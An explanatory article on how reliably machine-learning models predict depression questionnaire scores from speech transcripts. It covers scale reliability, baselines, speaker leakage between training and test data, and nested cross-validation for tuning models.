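# How reliable is machine-learning prediction of depression severity from speech transcripts?

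## What is predicted, and how a transcript becomes a score

Machine-learning models estimate a person's score on a depression scale from a transcript of their speech. To build one, researchers record people talking, transcribe the recordings, and fit a statistical model that links the wording of each transcript to the speaker's score from a questionnaire or a clinician. The fitted model can then estimate a score from a new person's transcript.

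Predicting depression severity from speech is attractive because talk is easier to collect than completed questionnaires. Depression has no blood test, so monitoring it depends on people filling in the same form repeatedly, and many stop. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* that more depressed participants in digital health studies tend to drop out earlier. They therefore use ordinary conversations with their company's mental-health chatbot to estimate scores.

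### Depression scales and their cut-offs

Most of these studies try to predict a score on the Patient Health Questionnaire. Its PHQ-9 form covers the nine symptoms in the diagnostic criteria for major depression. Respondents give each symptom a 0 if it has not troubled them in the last fortnight, and up to 3 if they have had it almost daily, so the highest possible total is 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of the mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe bands. The PHQ-8 leaves out the item on suicidal thoughts and runs from 0 to 24. On both forms, a total of 10 or more is the usual threshold for a positive screen. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), another self-report scale, has 21 items and runs from 0 to 63.

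A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more is a positive screen for major depression but does not establish a diagnosis. That cut-off identifies 71 to 87% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in 88 to 95% of those without it, according to the figures in *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*. The best cut-off varies between countries. It was 8 in *Validation and calibration of the patient health questionnaire (PHQ-9) in Argentina*, and 11 or 12 for the Icelandic version in *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older*.

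An interviewer scores a clinician-rated scale. The Hamilton scale (HAMD) has 17 items, and the interviewer chooses among described levels for each. Guilt, for example, is scored 0 if absent, 1 for self-reproach, 2 for rumination over past errors, 3 for delusions of guilt and 4 for accusatory voices. In the trial used in *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy*, a total of 14 or more counted as moderate depression and 25 or more as severe. The Montgomery–Åsberg scale (MADRS) works similarly.

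Self-report and clinician ratings overlap only in part. Among psychiatric hospital patients in *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder*, clinician-rated Hamilton totals accounted for 37% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals, a correlation of about 0.61. Two self-report scales, the PHQ-9 and the BDI, correlated at 0.88 in the Argentine patients. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, but it suggests that a model could predict a patient's questionnaire score perfectly and still miss much of what a clinician would record.

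### How measurement error caps accuracy

The same person's questionnaire score can also vary from one sitting to the next. When people took the PHQ-9 twice within 48 hours, their totals correlated at 0.84, a figure that *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Psychological Correlates in College Students* cites from the validation literature. Among 54 of the hospital patients, totals taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.74, though some of that difference must be real change in how they felt. Careless answers also make scores less reliable. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare users' PHQ-9 totals with their conversations, and it found direct contradictions in 10.1% of cases. Another 7.1% of users had given the same answer to every item, which may mean they were rushing.

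Psychometricians write an observed score as true severity plus random error, X = T + E. The scale's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If the error has nothing to do with the prediction P, then

r(P, X) = r(P, T) × √ρ

where r is a correlation. The largest value r(P, T) can take is 1, so no predictor, however good, can correlate with the questionnaire above √ρ. A reliability of 0.84 gives a cap of 0.92, and 0.74 gives 0.86. A model that tracks true severity at 0.70 would show only 0.60 against the less reliable scores. The corresponding cap on R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, is ρ itself.

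Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, take a rating scale's agreement with itself as the theoretical upper limit on how well its scores can be predicted. The formula sets the limit somewhat higher, because error from two sittings lowers a test–retest correlation, while error from only one lowers a prediction's correlation. This is how predictions from written answers in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* could reach a correlation of 0.85, slightly above the scales' own test–retest correlations of 0.71 to 0.84. The assumption about the error, E, matters more. Someone who plays down symptoms on the form may also do so in conversation, and a model can then learn to predict the error along with the severity, which raises its correlation without making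 it better at measuring the illness.

A scale's reliability depends on the group of people being measured. In *Understanding personalized dynamics to inform precision medicine*, the internal consistency of the Hamilton scale, which measures how strongly its items correlate with one another, was only 0.52 among 255 depressed inpatients at admission and 0.79 six weeks later. A likely reason is that newly admitted patients are all quite ill, so the true differences between them are small compared with the measurement error. The cap on prediction accuracy is therefore lowest in a ward of similar patients, where a doctor might most want help telling them apart.

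Noisy scores also harm models during training. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added random noise to cognitive test scores and grip strength, then tried to predict them from brain scans. R² halved as reliability fell from about 0.9 to 0.6. The formula alone accounts for a loss of a third. The rest is presumably because the models fitted noise.

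### From a recording to a score

The most widely used recordings come from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), which contains 189 English interviews of 7 to 33 minutes. Adults, including US veterans, talked with an animated interviewer called Ellie, who was controlled by a hidden human operator. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 57 of them (30.2%) scored 10 or more. An extension, E-DAIC, adds interviews with a fully automatic Ellie, for a total of 275.

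The first step is to transcribe the interview. DAIC-WOZ comes with manual transcripts, while newer projects often use speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper. Transcription errors can affect the results. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) replaced manual transcripts with automatic ones and kept everything else the same. This typically flipped 5% of screening decisions, and 37% in the worst configuration. The developer must also decide whose words to keep, since the transcript includes both the interviewer's questions and the participant's answers.

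Next, the text has to be turned into numbers. The oldest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a program that tallies how many of a speaker's words fall into categories such as pronouns or negative emotion. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* (2025) used Whisper to transcribe recordings of 241 people in Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia talking about their past week, then ran LIWC on the text. Depressed speakers used more first-person and negative words, and averaged 120 words compared with 135 for the others. A model can use such differences between group averages, but they don't determine whether a particular speaker is depressed.

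TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) adjusts the counts to give more weight to words that occur in fewer transcripts. It multiplies a word's share of the transcript by the logarithm of the total number of transcripts divided by the number that contain the word. If "exhausted" makes up 1% of one transcript and occurs in 10 of 100 transcripts, its weight is 0.01 × ln(10), or about 0.023. The word "the" occurs in all 100, so its weight is 0 however often the speaker says it, because ln(1) is 0.

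Word counts ignore order, so they are identical for "I'm not sad, I'm tired" and "I'm not tired, I'm sad". An embedding avoids this by using a language model to convert the passage into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Natural Language Response Formats* reports that when researchers re-analysed written descriptions with a language model instead of an order-blind method, correlations with rating scales rose from 0.19–0.49 to 0.61–0.74.

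A regression then maps the numbers to a score. In its simplest form,

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where the x's are the features, and training picks the weights b that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. With more features than people, which is normal when embeddings meet a clinical sample, many sets of weights fit the training scores exactly, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small.

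*Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* (Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, 2023) uses neural networks for every step from transcript to score on DAIC-WOZ. One network converts each dialogue turn into an embedding, a second combines these in order into an embedding of the interview, and a final layer outputs eight numbers between 0 and 3, one for each PHQ-8 symptom. For the interview in question, these might be 1.2, 0.9, 1.8, 1.6, 0.7, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Their sum, 8.4, puts the speaker in the mild band and below the cut-off.

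Tieleman and colleagues adapted a large language model, Qwen 3.5, to output a single PHQ-9 estimate instead of text. They started from 3,111 users with real scores. The estimates tended towards the average of the sample, which was mostly depressed. Of the 29 test users in the lowest severity band, the model placed only one in that band.

A language model can also be asked for a score without this training. Lin gave language models the transcript, an instruction, one PHQ-8 item and its answer options, repeated this for all eight items and summed the answers. In another version, Lin asked for a single total from 0 to 24. The instruction was to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, to rate as an experienced psychiatrist would, or to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reports. Lin also computed the probability the model assigned to each answer option. If these are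 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answers 0 to 3, the most likely answer is 1 and the probability-weighted average is 1.4. Either can be used as the item's score.

A regression is trained on real patients' transcripts and scores, so it learns what kind of transcript corresponds to a score of 12. A prompted model relies only on the wording of the prompt and its general training, so it can rank people sensibly by severity but still score them all too high, which is a calibration error.

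### What the accuracy figures mean

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance, in scale points, between predicted score ŷ and actual score y:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷ − y|

R² compares the squared errors with those of someone who knew only the average score ȳ of the people tested:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The mean-prediction baseline gives everyone the average score of the training sample. R² (the coefficient of determination) is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average score of the test sample, and negative for worse ones. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive screen gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

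Suppose eight people take a test, and the training sample's average was 6.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | MAE | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual PHQ-8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 14 | | | |
| Baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Scrambled model | 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3.75 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Shifted model | 4.75 | 5.75 | 6.75 | 7.75 | 8.75 | 10.75 | 15.75 | 17.75 | 3.75 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

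The baseline achieves a respectable-looking mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.75 points on a 24-point scale without using anyone's speech. The scrambled model does no better, and it predicts a score of 5 for H, the most depressed person. The shifted model has the same MAE but ranks everyone correctly, and subtracting 3.75 from each prediction would make it perfect. Predicting 4.5 for everyone, the middle of these scores, would lower the MAE to 3.5 but would not flag anyone as depressed.

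Some published models do little better than always predicting the mean, and some do worse. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, trained a text model on DAIC-WOZ participants' answers and tested it on other participants. Its MAE was 4.76, compared with 4.77 for always predicting the mean, and its R² was −0.24. Of the 66 DAIC-WOZ studies they assessed, four reported R². In the 2017 Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge, a competition on the same corpus, the organisers' reference model had an MAE of 5.88 on the development interviews, and Gong (2018), in *Topic Modeling Based Multi-modal Depression Detection*, showed that always predicting the mean gave 5.50. Among the eight symptoms that Milintsevich and colleagues predicted, slowed or restless movement had the lowest MAE, 0.44, but most participants score near zero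 on it, and the model's squared errors were about 95% of those from always predicting the mean.

An MAE means little without the baseline error from the same sample. The baseline error is smaller when scores vary less, and Danylenko and Unold cite European population surveys in which the standard deviation of PHQ-8 scores runs from 2.7 to 4.5, against about 6.5 in the DAIC-WOZ test set. An MAE below the baseline in DAIC-WOZ could therefore be above it in a general practice. Even a perfect prediction of true severity would miss the questionnaire score by about two points on average, assuming a standard deviation of 6.5, a reliability of 0.84 and roughly normal errors.

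### The inference and its premises

Suppose a model clears its baseline comfortably. The tempting conclusion is that it scored well in a study, so a clinician can rely on its score for this patient. That holds only if all of the following do:

1. The people in the test were new to the model, with none of their speech in the training data.
2. The developers made every modelling choice, including which features to keep or compress, without looking at the test data.
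3. The reported figure is not a lucky result from a small sample, or the best of many attempts on the same benchmark.
4. The transcript did not already contain the answers to the questions behind the score.
5. The accuracy holds for the distinction the clinician needs, which may be between two patients or between this month and last, and not just between patients and healthy volunteers.
6. The score means the same thing in the patient's language, and the model keeps its accuracy among people like this patient.
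7. Another model with the same accuracy would give this patient much the same score.
8. Acting on the score leaves patients better off than the care they would otherwise get, and someone has tested that before putting the model to use.

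## Testing on people the model has not heard

A model should be tested on people who were not in its training data. If it trains on half of a patient's interview and the patient's score, it can give the right score for the other half by recognising the patient, without having learned anything about depression.

Clinical samples are small, which limits how many people researchers can set aside for testing. Setting aside a fifth of the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews leaves only 38 people to test on. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The researcher divides the data into k parts, called folds, trains a model on all but one and tests it on the fold left out. This is repeated until every fold has served once as the test, and the results are averaged. With k = 5, each model trains on 80% of the data, and every recording gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it. When each fold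 holds a single person, researchers call the procedure leave-one-subject-out.

### Splitting by person or by recording

Many datasets contain several recordings of each person, or one long interview that researchers cut into dozens of pieces. Researchers can assign the pieces to folds at random (record-wise splitting) or keep all of one person's pieces in the same fold (subject-wise splitting). Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, show the difference with four imaginary people and a model that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to who has the disease, and a model tested on people outside its training data gets about half of them right. If each person supplies ten measurements and these are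 split at random, the training data will include other walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second, all labelled "healthy", and the model will score 100% because it has learned to identify the four walkers.

Speaker leakage, the same fault in speech data, occurs when recordings of one person appear in both the training and test sets. It is especially harmful in depression research because each person usually has one score for all their speech. In DAIC-WOZ, for example, every piece of a participant's interview carries the same PHQ-8 total. A model that recognizes a speaker from the training set can therefore predict that person's score without detecting any sign of depression.

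Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on motion-sensor data from the phones of 30 people doing six everyday activities. With random splitting, the model misclassified only 2% of the records, even with data from just two people. With splitting by person, the error was 27% for two people and about 7% for thirty. They then simulated patients and healthy people, and compared each method's error estimate with the true error on ten new simulated people. Splitting by person gave a close estimate, but random splitting greatly underestimated the error. The gap between the methods narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart, but it remained with 32 people.

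Max Little, who reviewed Saeb et al., disputes this advice in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. He argues that people's data often form separate clusters, so holding out a whole person removes part of the pattern from the training data. The model may then do badly because it has too little to learn from, rather than because it had relied on recognizing individuals. He adds that splitting by person leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can score well by detecting age.

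He is right about age. His objection that testing on new people leaves their clusters out of the training data applies in the clinic too, because a new patient's cluster is also missing from that data. Saeb's group reply that testing on new people is harder, but is the relevant test when the aim is to diagnose people the model has not heard. They also doubt the prospects of start-ups that rely on the easier test.

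### How much leakage adds

In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how having the same people in the training and test data affects accuracy on DAIC-WOZ sound recordings. They cut the interviews into 6,545 pieces, set aside 38 participants and used half of those people's pieces as the test set. They trained each model twice, on 5,117 pieces each time. One training set came entirely from the other 151 participants. In the other, they replaced 714 of those pieces with the test participants' remaining pieces. A network built on Wav2Vec 2.0, a model pretrained on large amounts of speech, classified 97.65% of the test pieces correctly with the overlap and 58.74% without it. About 70% of DAIC-WOZ participants score below the cut-off for depression, so labelling everyone "not depressed" would probably have been more accurate than the network trained without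 the overlap.

The overlapping version could also identify the speaker 91% of the time, against 2.6% by chance. Yeh and colleagues tried to remove this ability by penalising the model during training for encoding speaker identity. Speaker recognition fell to 67%, but accuracy stayed at 94.78% on the overlapping test and reached only 62.36% on new people. Another family of models, which recognised speakers 10% of the time or less, gained at most about eight percentage points from the overlap.

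The overlapping pieces came from the same interview, so the network may have matched the room and microphone as well as the voice. Each participant also had only one score, whereas a returning patient's score may have changed since the last visit. The experiment therefore does not represent a returning patient, although Yeh and colleagues present it as a simulation of repeated diagnosis.

Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Detection*, found leakage with a much cruder model. They took recordings of people reading the same short passage aloud, cut each in half and averaged 60 measures of the sound's frequencies over each half. To classify a second half, the model looked up the five most similar first halves and took the majority label. They judged it by Youden's J:

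J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's J is sensitivity (the share of depressed people the model correctly identifies) plus specificity (the share of non-depressed people it correctly identifies) minus 1. Guessing gives a J of 0 and perfect classification gives 1. Over 50 random splits, J averaged 0.11 when the first halves of the test people's transcripts were absent from the training data and 0.28 when they were present. Accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.67, so a reader who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect of this overlap. The method limits that effect because a person's own first half has one vote in five, so it can decide the outcome only when the other four votes split evenly.

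### Recognising a speaker from the words alone

Both experiments used audio, but transcripts also carry some information about who is speaking. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if two transcripts came from the same speaker. The transcripts were of telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics. To stop the models relying on subject matter, the researchers paired each speaker's calls on different topics and paired different speakers on the same topic. The best model had an AUC of 0.71 on human transcripts and between 0.67 and 0.74 on the output of five speech-recognition systems. Transcription errors did little to hide the speaker, possibly because the software's misspellings reflect the speaker's pronunciation.

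Researchers replaced every word in the transcripts with the same random word, "lucubratory". The models still did better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.67, because people differ in how long they talk at a stretch. The AUC fell to about 0.57 on transcripts that divided the turns differently, so part of this signal came from the formatting.

Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023), in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, found that models became markedly worse at recognizing speakers as the topic was controlled more tightly. Counting features of style can avoid this problem. The method that Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) describe in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts* did best under the tightest control.

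Depression datasets usually have no such control. Someone who mentions a divorce early in an interview is likely to return to it, and someone who records a message every fortnight may mention the same job, children or illnesses each time. An embedding captures subject matter, so it can link these passages to one person. The telephone experiments show that leakage through text is possible, but they did not measure how much it adds to a depression model's accuracy. It probably inflates accuracy by less than the 39 points that Yeh and colleagues found for sound.

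### How common leakage is, and what survives without it

Sha and colleagues re-examined 25 studies from a systematic review of depression detection from speech, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. They concluded that 12 had leakage or a high risk of it, usually because the researchers had put the same speakers in the training and test sets. They point to a specific overlap in the paper or its code for eight of these studies and infer it for the other four, for example from training and validation error curves that match suspiciously well.

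Leakage does not explain why some of these studies reported better results than others. The J values that Sha and colleagues list average 0.57 for the 12 suspect studies and 0.56 for the other 13. However, the studies used different models and data, and some of the other 13 may have had other faults or leakage that was not apparent from their papers. The difference was larger among the 62 studies of phones and wearable sensors that Saeb and colleagues reviewed. The 28 that split their data by record had a median error of 5.6%, against 13% for those that split by person.

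*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) reports that Danylenko and Unold found definite leakage in at least six of the 66 DAIC-WOZ studies they reviewed, and could not rule it out in another 16 because the papers described their splits too vaguely.

Sha and colleagues then tested models on a larger dataset, with no speaker in both the training and test data. The dataset, Bridge2AI, contains voice recordings from clinics in North America, and 773 of the people in it had completed the PHQ-9. About 13% of them scored 10 or more. J was 0.08 for a logistic regression, 0.02 for a support vector machine, 0.01 for a random forest and 0.00 for a neural network that followed the sound over time. The random forest's accuracy was 78%, lower than the roughly 87% that would come from calling nobody depressed.

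The models in this test received acoustic measurements, not transcripts, of participants reading a set passage or retelling a story. Everyone who read the passage accurately would have produced the same transcript. The result is therefore a reason for caution about predicting depression from voice, but it does not show what a model could learn from people's own words about their lives.

Ishikawa and Duke trained a network on embeddings of E-DAIC participants' answers and tested it with leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, so the prediction for each of the 275 participants came from a model trained on the other 274. Its AUC was 0.65. They also prompted gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, to estimate PHQ-8 scores from the full dialogue, without training it on the corpus. Its AUC was 0.83, and combining the two gave 0.77. Speaker leakage cannot explain the prompted model's result unless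 the interviews were in its original training text, which Ishikawa and Duke think unlikely because access to the corpus is restricted. These results are some evidence that transcripts carry information about depression in people a model was not trained on, though the network trained on this small corpus extracted only a little of it.

### When the model already knows the patient

So far, the models have been tested on people they had not heard. A clinic that monitors a patient for months has that patient's earlier recordings and scores, and can reasonably train a model on them. A general model applies the same rule to everyone, while a personalised model adapts to one patient's history. Testing a personalised model fairly is difficult.

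Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues (*Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, 2024) studied 30 hospital patients in Mannheim undergoing sleep deprivation therapy. Staying awake for about 36 hours quickly lifts many patients' mood, but they can relapse within days, so severity changes a lot in a short time. Two or three times a day for up to 26 days, patients rated 14 symptoms from 0 to 3 and filmed themselves describing how they felt. After exclusions, 22 patients and 710 recordings remained. The researchers extracted 89 measures of speech, nearly all of them acoustic, and tried more than 500 modelling pipelines (combinations of processing steps, models and settings) with five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets.

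| Split | Test patients | Best R² |
|---|---|---|
| Five folds, grouped by patient | All new | −0.09 |
| Leave one patient out | All new | −3.57 |
| Earlier half of the calendar against later half | All new except three | 0.08 |
| Alternate recordings | All known | 0.34 |
| Random halves | All known | 0.31 |

None of the models was useful for new patients, and the 0.08 was not statistically different from chance. The R² of −3.57 is so low mainly because the test set contained one patient. R² then compares the model's errors with those from always predicting that patient's own average, and a model not trained on data from that patient usually gets the overall level wrong. Always predicting the training sample's median gave an R² of −3.62.

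Hartnagel and colleagues conclude that models need tailoring to the patient. That may be right, but their results have a simpler explanation. Differences between patients made up 47% of the variance in the ratings, and changes within patients the other 53%. Consider a rule that ignores speech and predicts each patient's average from the training half, which holds about 16 recordings per patient. If ratings scatter independently around that average, its expected score is

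R² ≈ 1 − 0.53 × (1 + 1/16) ≈ 0.44

The best speech model reached 0.34. It could have achieved this result by identifying patients and predicting roughly their usual level of depression, without detecting any changes in mood. The study's baseline predicted the same value for all patients, so it could not rule this out. To show that it detects changes in mood, a personalised model has to beat a baseline that predicts each patient's own average.

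Randomly splitting a patient's recordings over time can also let a model use scores from after the test date. Suppose the test includes a patient's Tuesday recording, and the training data include the same patient's scores from Monday and Wednesday. Mood tends to be similar on neighbouring days, so a model that identifies the patient and the period can estimate Tuesday's score from the other two. A clinician on Tuesday would not have Wednesday's score. Assigning alternate recordings to training and testing makes the problem more systematic, because almost every test recording then falls between two training recordings.

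Hartnagel and colleagues argue that the alternating split is justified because it gives the model examples of each patient both ill and recovered, which a clinic would have for someone with recurrent depression. To test that use, researchers would have to train on one episode and test on a later one. Their calendar split did not do this because recruitment lasted more than three years, so the later half of the data came mostly from different patients.

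In an earlier study of 30 patients over two weeks, personalisation reportedly raised the correlation between predicted and reported mood from 0.61 to 0.79. Unless the correlation was calculated within each patient, some of this gain may come from learning each person's usual mood, which raises a correlation across patients.

The right split depends on what the clinician wants to know:

| Clinical question | Training data | Test data | Baseline to beat |
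|---|---|---|---|
| How depressed is this new patient? | Other people | People absent from training | The training sample's average |
| How depressed is this known patient now? | Other people, plus the patient's earlier recordings and scores | The same patient's later recordings | The patient's earlier average, or latest score |
| Will the model work at a new clinic? | Patients from other clinics | All patients from a clinic left out | The training sample's average |

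A random split over time tests a narrower ability, such as estimating what a patient would have scored on a questionnaire they skipped last month, given the ones before and after it. A personalised system may need both of the first two tests, because it has no history for a new patient and must at first work as a general model.

Software makes it easy to split data by person. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) uses a routine that groups recordings by participant ID and keeps the proportion of depressed people similar in the training, validation and test sets. Varoquaux recommends testing on 10 to 20% of the data at a time, because testing on a single case gives a very noisy estimate of the error. A correct split keeps test speakers out of the training data, but as Saeb's group concede in their reply to Little, the developer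 has still seen those people's results and may have adjusted the model's settings to improve them.

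## Nested cross-validation

Anyone who builds a depression model has to choose settings that the training algorithm leaves open, such as how heavily to penalise large weights, which language model supplies the embeddings, and whether to fit a regression or a neural network. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters, and a complete set of them a configuration. They usually try many configurations in cross-validation and keep the one with the lowest error. This is a sensible way to choose a configuration, but the lowest error is a poor estimate of the error on new patients, because the same people's data were used both to select the configuration and to test it.

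*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* reports that Stone separated two uses of cross-validation in 1974, "cross-validatory choice" and "cross-validatory assessment". Nested cross-validation does both on the same dataset while keeping them separate.

### Why the winning configuration looks too good

Suppose a researcher compares 20 configurations, and each would have an MAE of exactly 5.0 points on new people. None is better than another. Cross-validation on a limited sample estimates each MAE with some noise, here with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the noise is normal and independent between configurations, the lowest of the 20 estimates is on average

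5.0 − 0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 4.4

where 1.87 is the average size of the largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. The researcher then reports 4.4 for a model whose true error is 5.0. If always predicting the mean also has an error of 5.0, the model appears to beat that baseline by more than half a point without being any better. The baseline gets no such help, since it has no settings to choose.

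A noise level of 0.3 points is realistic with 160 people. If prediction errors are roughly normal and the mean absolute error is 5 points, the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 3.8, and dividing that by the square root of 160 gives 0.3. With 40 people, the noise and the bias both double.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) explains the bias in terms of chance. If each estimate is equally likely to overstate or understate a model's performance, the probability that at least one of K independent estimates overstates it is 1 − (1/2)^K. With 20 configurations, the probability that none of the estimates is too high is about one in a million.

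Independence is a worst case. All 20 configurations are tested on the same people, and someone who hides their symptoms will probably get too low a score from every one of them. Errors of that kind raise or lower all the estimates together, so they can't favour one configuration over another. If every pair of estimates correlates at c, the expected lowest estimate becomes

5.0 − 0.3 × √(1 − c) × m(K)

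where m(K) is the average largest of K standard normal draws.

| Configurations tried (K) | m(K) | Best apparent MAE, independent noise | Best apparent MAE, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.65 | 4.84 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.25 | 4.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.03 | 4.57 |

If the candidate models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bias from selecting the best score is less than half what it would be with independent errors. Twenty versions of the same regression with different penalty strengths probably have even more closely correlated errors, so tuning that one setting adds little bias. A search across different embeddings, neural networks and prompts produces less similar errors, so chance can inflate the best score more.

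In real searches, some configurations are better than others, and the one with the best score is usually one of the good ones. Its score reflects both real improvement and luck, and the researcher can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to lower its cross-validated error. That error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the tuning had started to fit quirks of the sample.

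### The procedure

In nested cross-validation, an outer loop holds out people for testing, and an inner loop runs the whole search for a configuration using only the remaining people. With 5 outer folds, 3 inner folds and 20 configurations, the procedure is as follows:

```
split the people into 5 outer folds
for each outer fold:
    development = everyone outside this fold
    split development into 3 inner folds, by person
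    for each of the 20 configurations:
        for each inner fold:
            fit the whole pipeline on the other 2 inner folds
            measure its MAE on this inner fold
        average the 3 MAEs
    best = the configuration with the lowest average
    refit the whole pipeline with "best" on all of development
    predict the people in the outer fold, once
compute MAE, R² and AUC from the outer predictions only
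```

With 5 outer folds, 3 inner folds and 20 configurations, nested cross-validation takes 5 × 3 × 20 = 300 inner fits and 5 refits, for a total of 305. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the general count as Kₒ(Kᵢ × L + 1), for Kₒ outer folds, Kᵢ inner folds and L configurations. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the same 20 configurations takes 100 fits.

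On DAIC-WOZ, each outer fold would hold about 38 people and leave 151 for development. Each inner model would train on about 101 of those and be scored on the other 50. The lowest inner score in each round has the same bias as the 4.4 in the example, so it is used only to pick a configuration. The outer predictions don't have that bias, because that choice didn't use data from the people in the outer fold.

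"The whole pipeline" includes every step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing values, rescaling, selecting features, compressing them, and setting the cut-off for a positive screen. *Multimodal Prediction of Future Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents*, which compared five kinds of model for predicting depression scores three months ahead, therefore refitted its standardisation and principal component analysis within the training folds. Embeddings from a frozen language model are an exception. Baygin and colleagues allow researchers to reuse features across folds if the extractor was fixed independently of the current labels, which saves most of the computing time for transcripts.

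Prompts count as settings too. A researcher who tries ten wordings of a prompt on the same interviews and reports the best score has tuned on the test data, even though the language model never trained on those interviews.

If people contribute several recordings, both loops need to split by person. Baygin and colleagues describe a design that splits only the outer loop this way. The inner loop then selects for configurations that are good at recognising speakers, and the researcher refits one of those and tests it on new people. The outer score is still a fair estimate of that model's performance, but the model is worse than the data could have produced.

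The number of folds depends on the size of the smallest group. *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States*, a study of speech and language, used ten outer folds to separate 60 people with bipolar disorder from 99 healthy people. It used five outer folds for comparisons in which the smaller group had 20 to 32 people.

### How much bias nesting removes

Varma and Simon tested the procedure on at least 1,000 generated datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features that did not differ between the classes. Any classifier should be wrong half the time on such data. After tuning, cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which has one setting, and 41.7% for a support vector machine with two settings. On 20,000 new samples, both were wrong 50% of the time. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the cross-validated error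 was more than 20 percentage points too low.

With nesting, the error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute the small excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't be the reason, since a classifier trained on noise is wrong half the time whatever the sample size. A more likely cause is their use of leave-one-out testing in the outer loop. Removing one sample leaves 19 in its class and 20 in the other, and shifts the class averages slightly away from it, which biases the prediction towards the wrong class.

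In leave-one-out testing, a model that always predicts the average depression score of the other participants will predict a slightly lower score when the person left out is severely depressed. Its predictions therefore correlate at exactly −1 with the true scores, so a slightly negative correlation in a leave-one-out study may just mean that the model learned nothing.

The bias is smaller on larger samples with fewer features. Cawley and Talbot compared two ways of tuning classifiers on 13 standard datasets. One tuned them afresh on each training set. The other, a shortcut, tuned them on only the first five training sets and kept those settings for the rest. The shortcut lowered the apparent error by 1.0 percentage point on a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases, and by 0.01 points on a different dataset with 1,000. The 1.0-point drop is much larger than the 0.14-point difference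 between the three classifiers on the heart-disease data when each was tuned afresh. Across all 13 datasets, the shortcut made one classifier look significantly better than two others that were really about as good.

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) again used pure noise, with samples of 20 to 1,000 people. When they made all their modelling choices on the full data and then cross-validated, accuracy stayed above 50% even with 1,000 people. Nested cross-validation and a single untouched test set both gave about 50% at every sample size.

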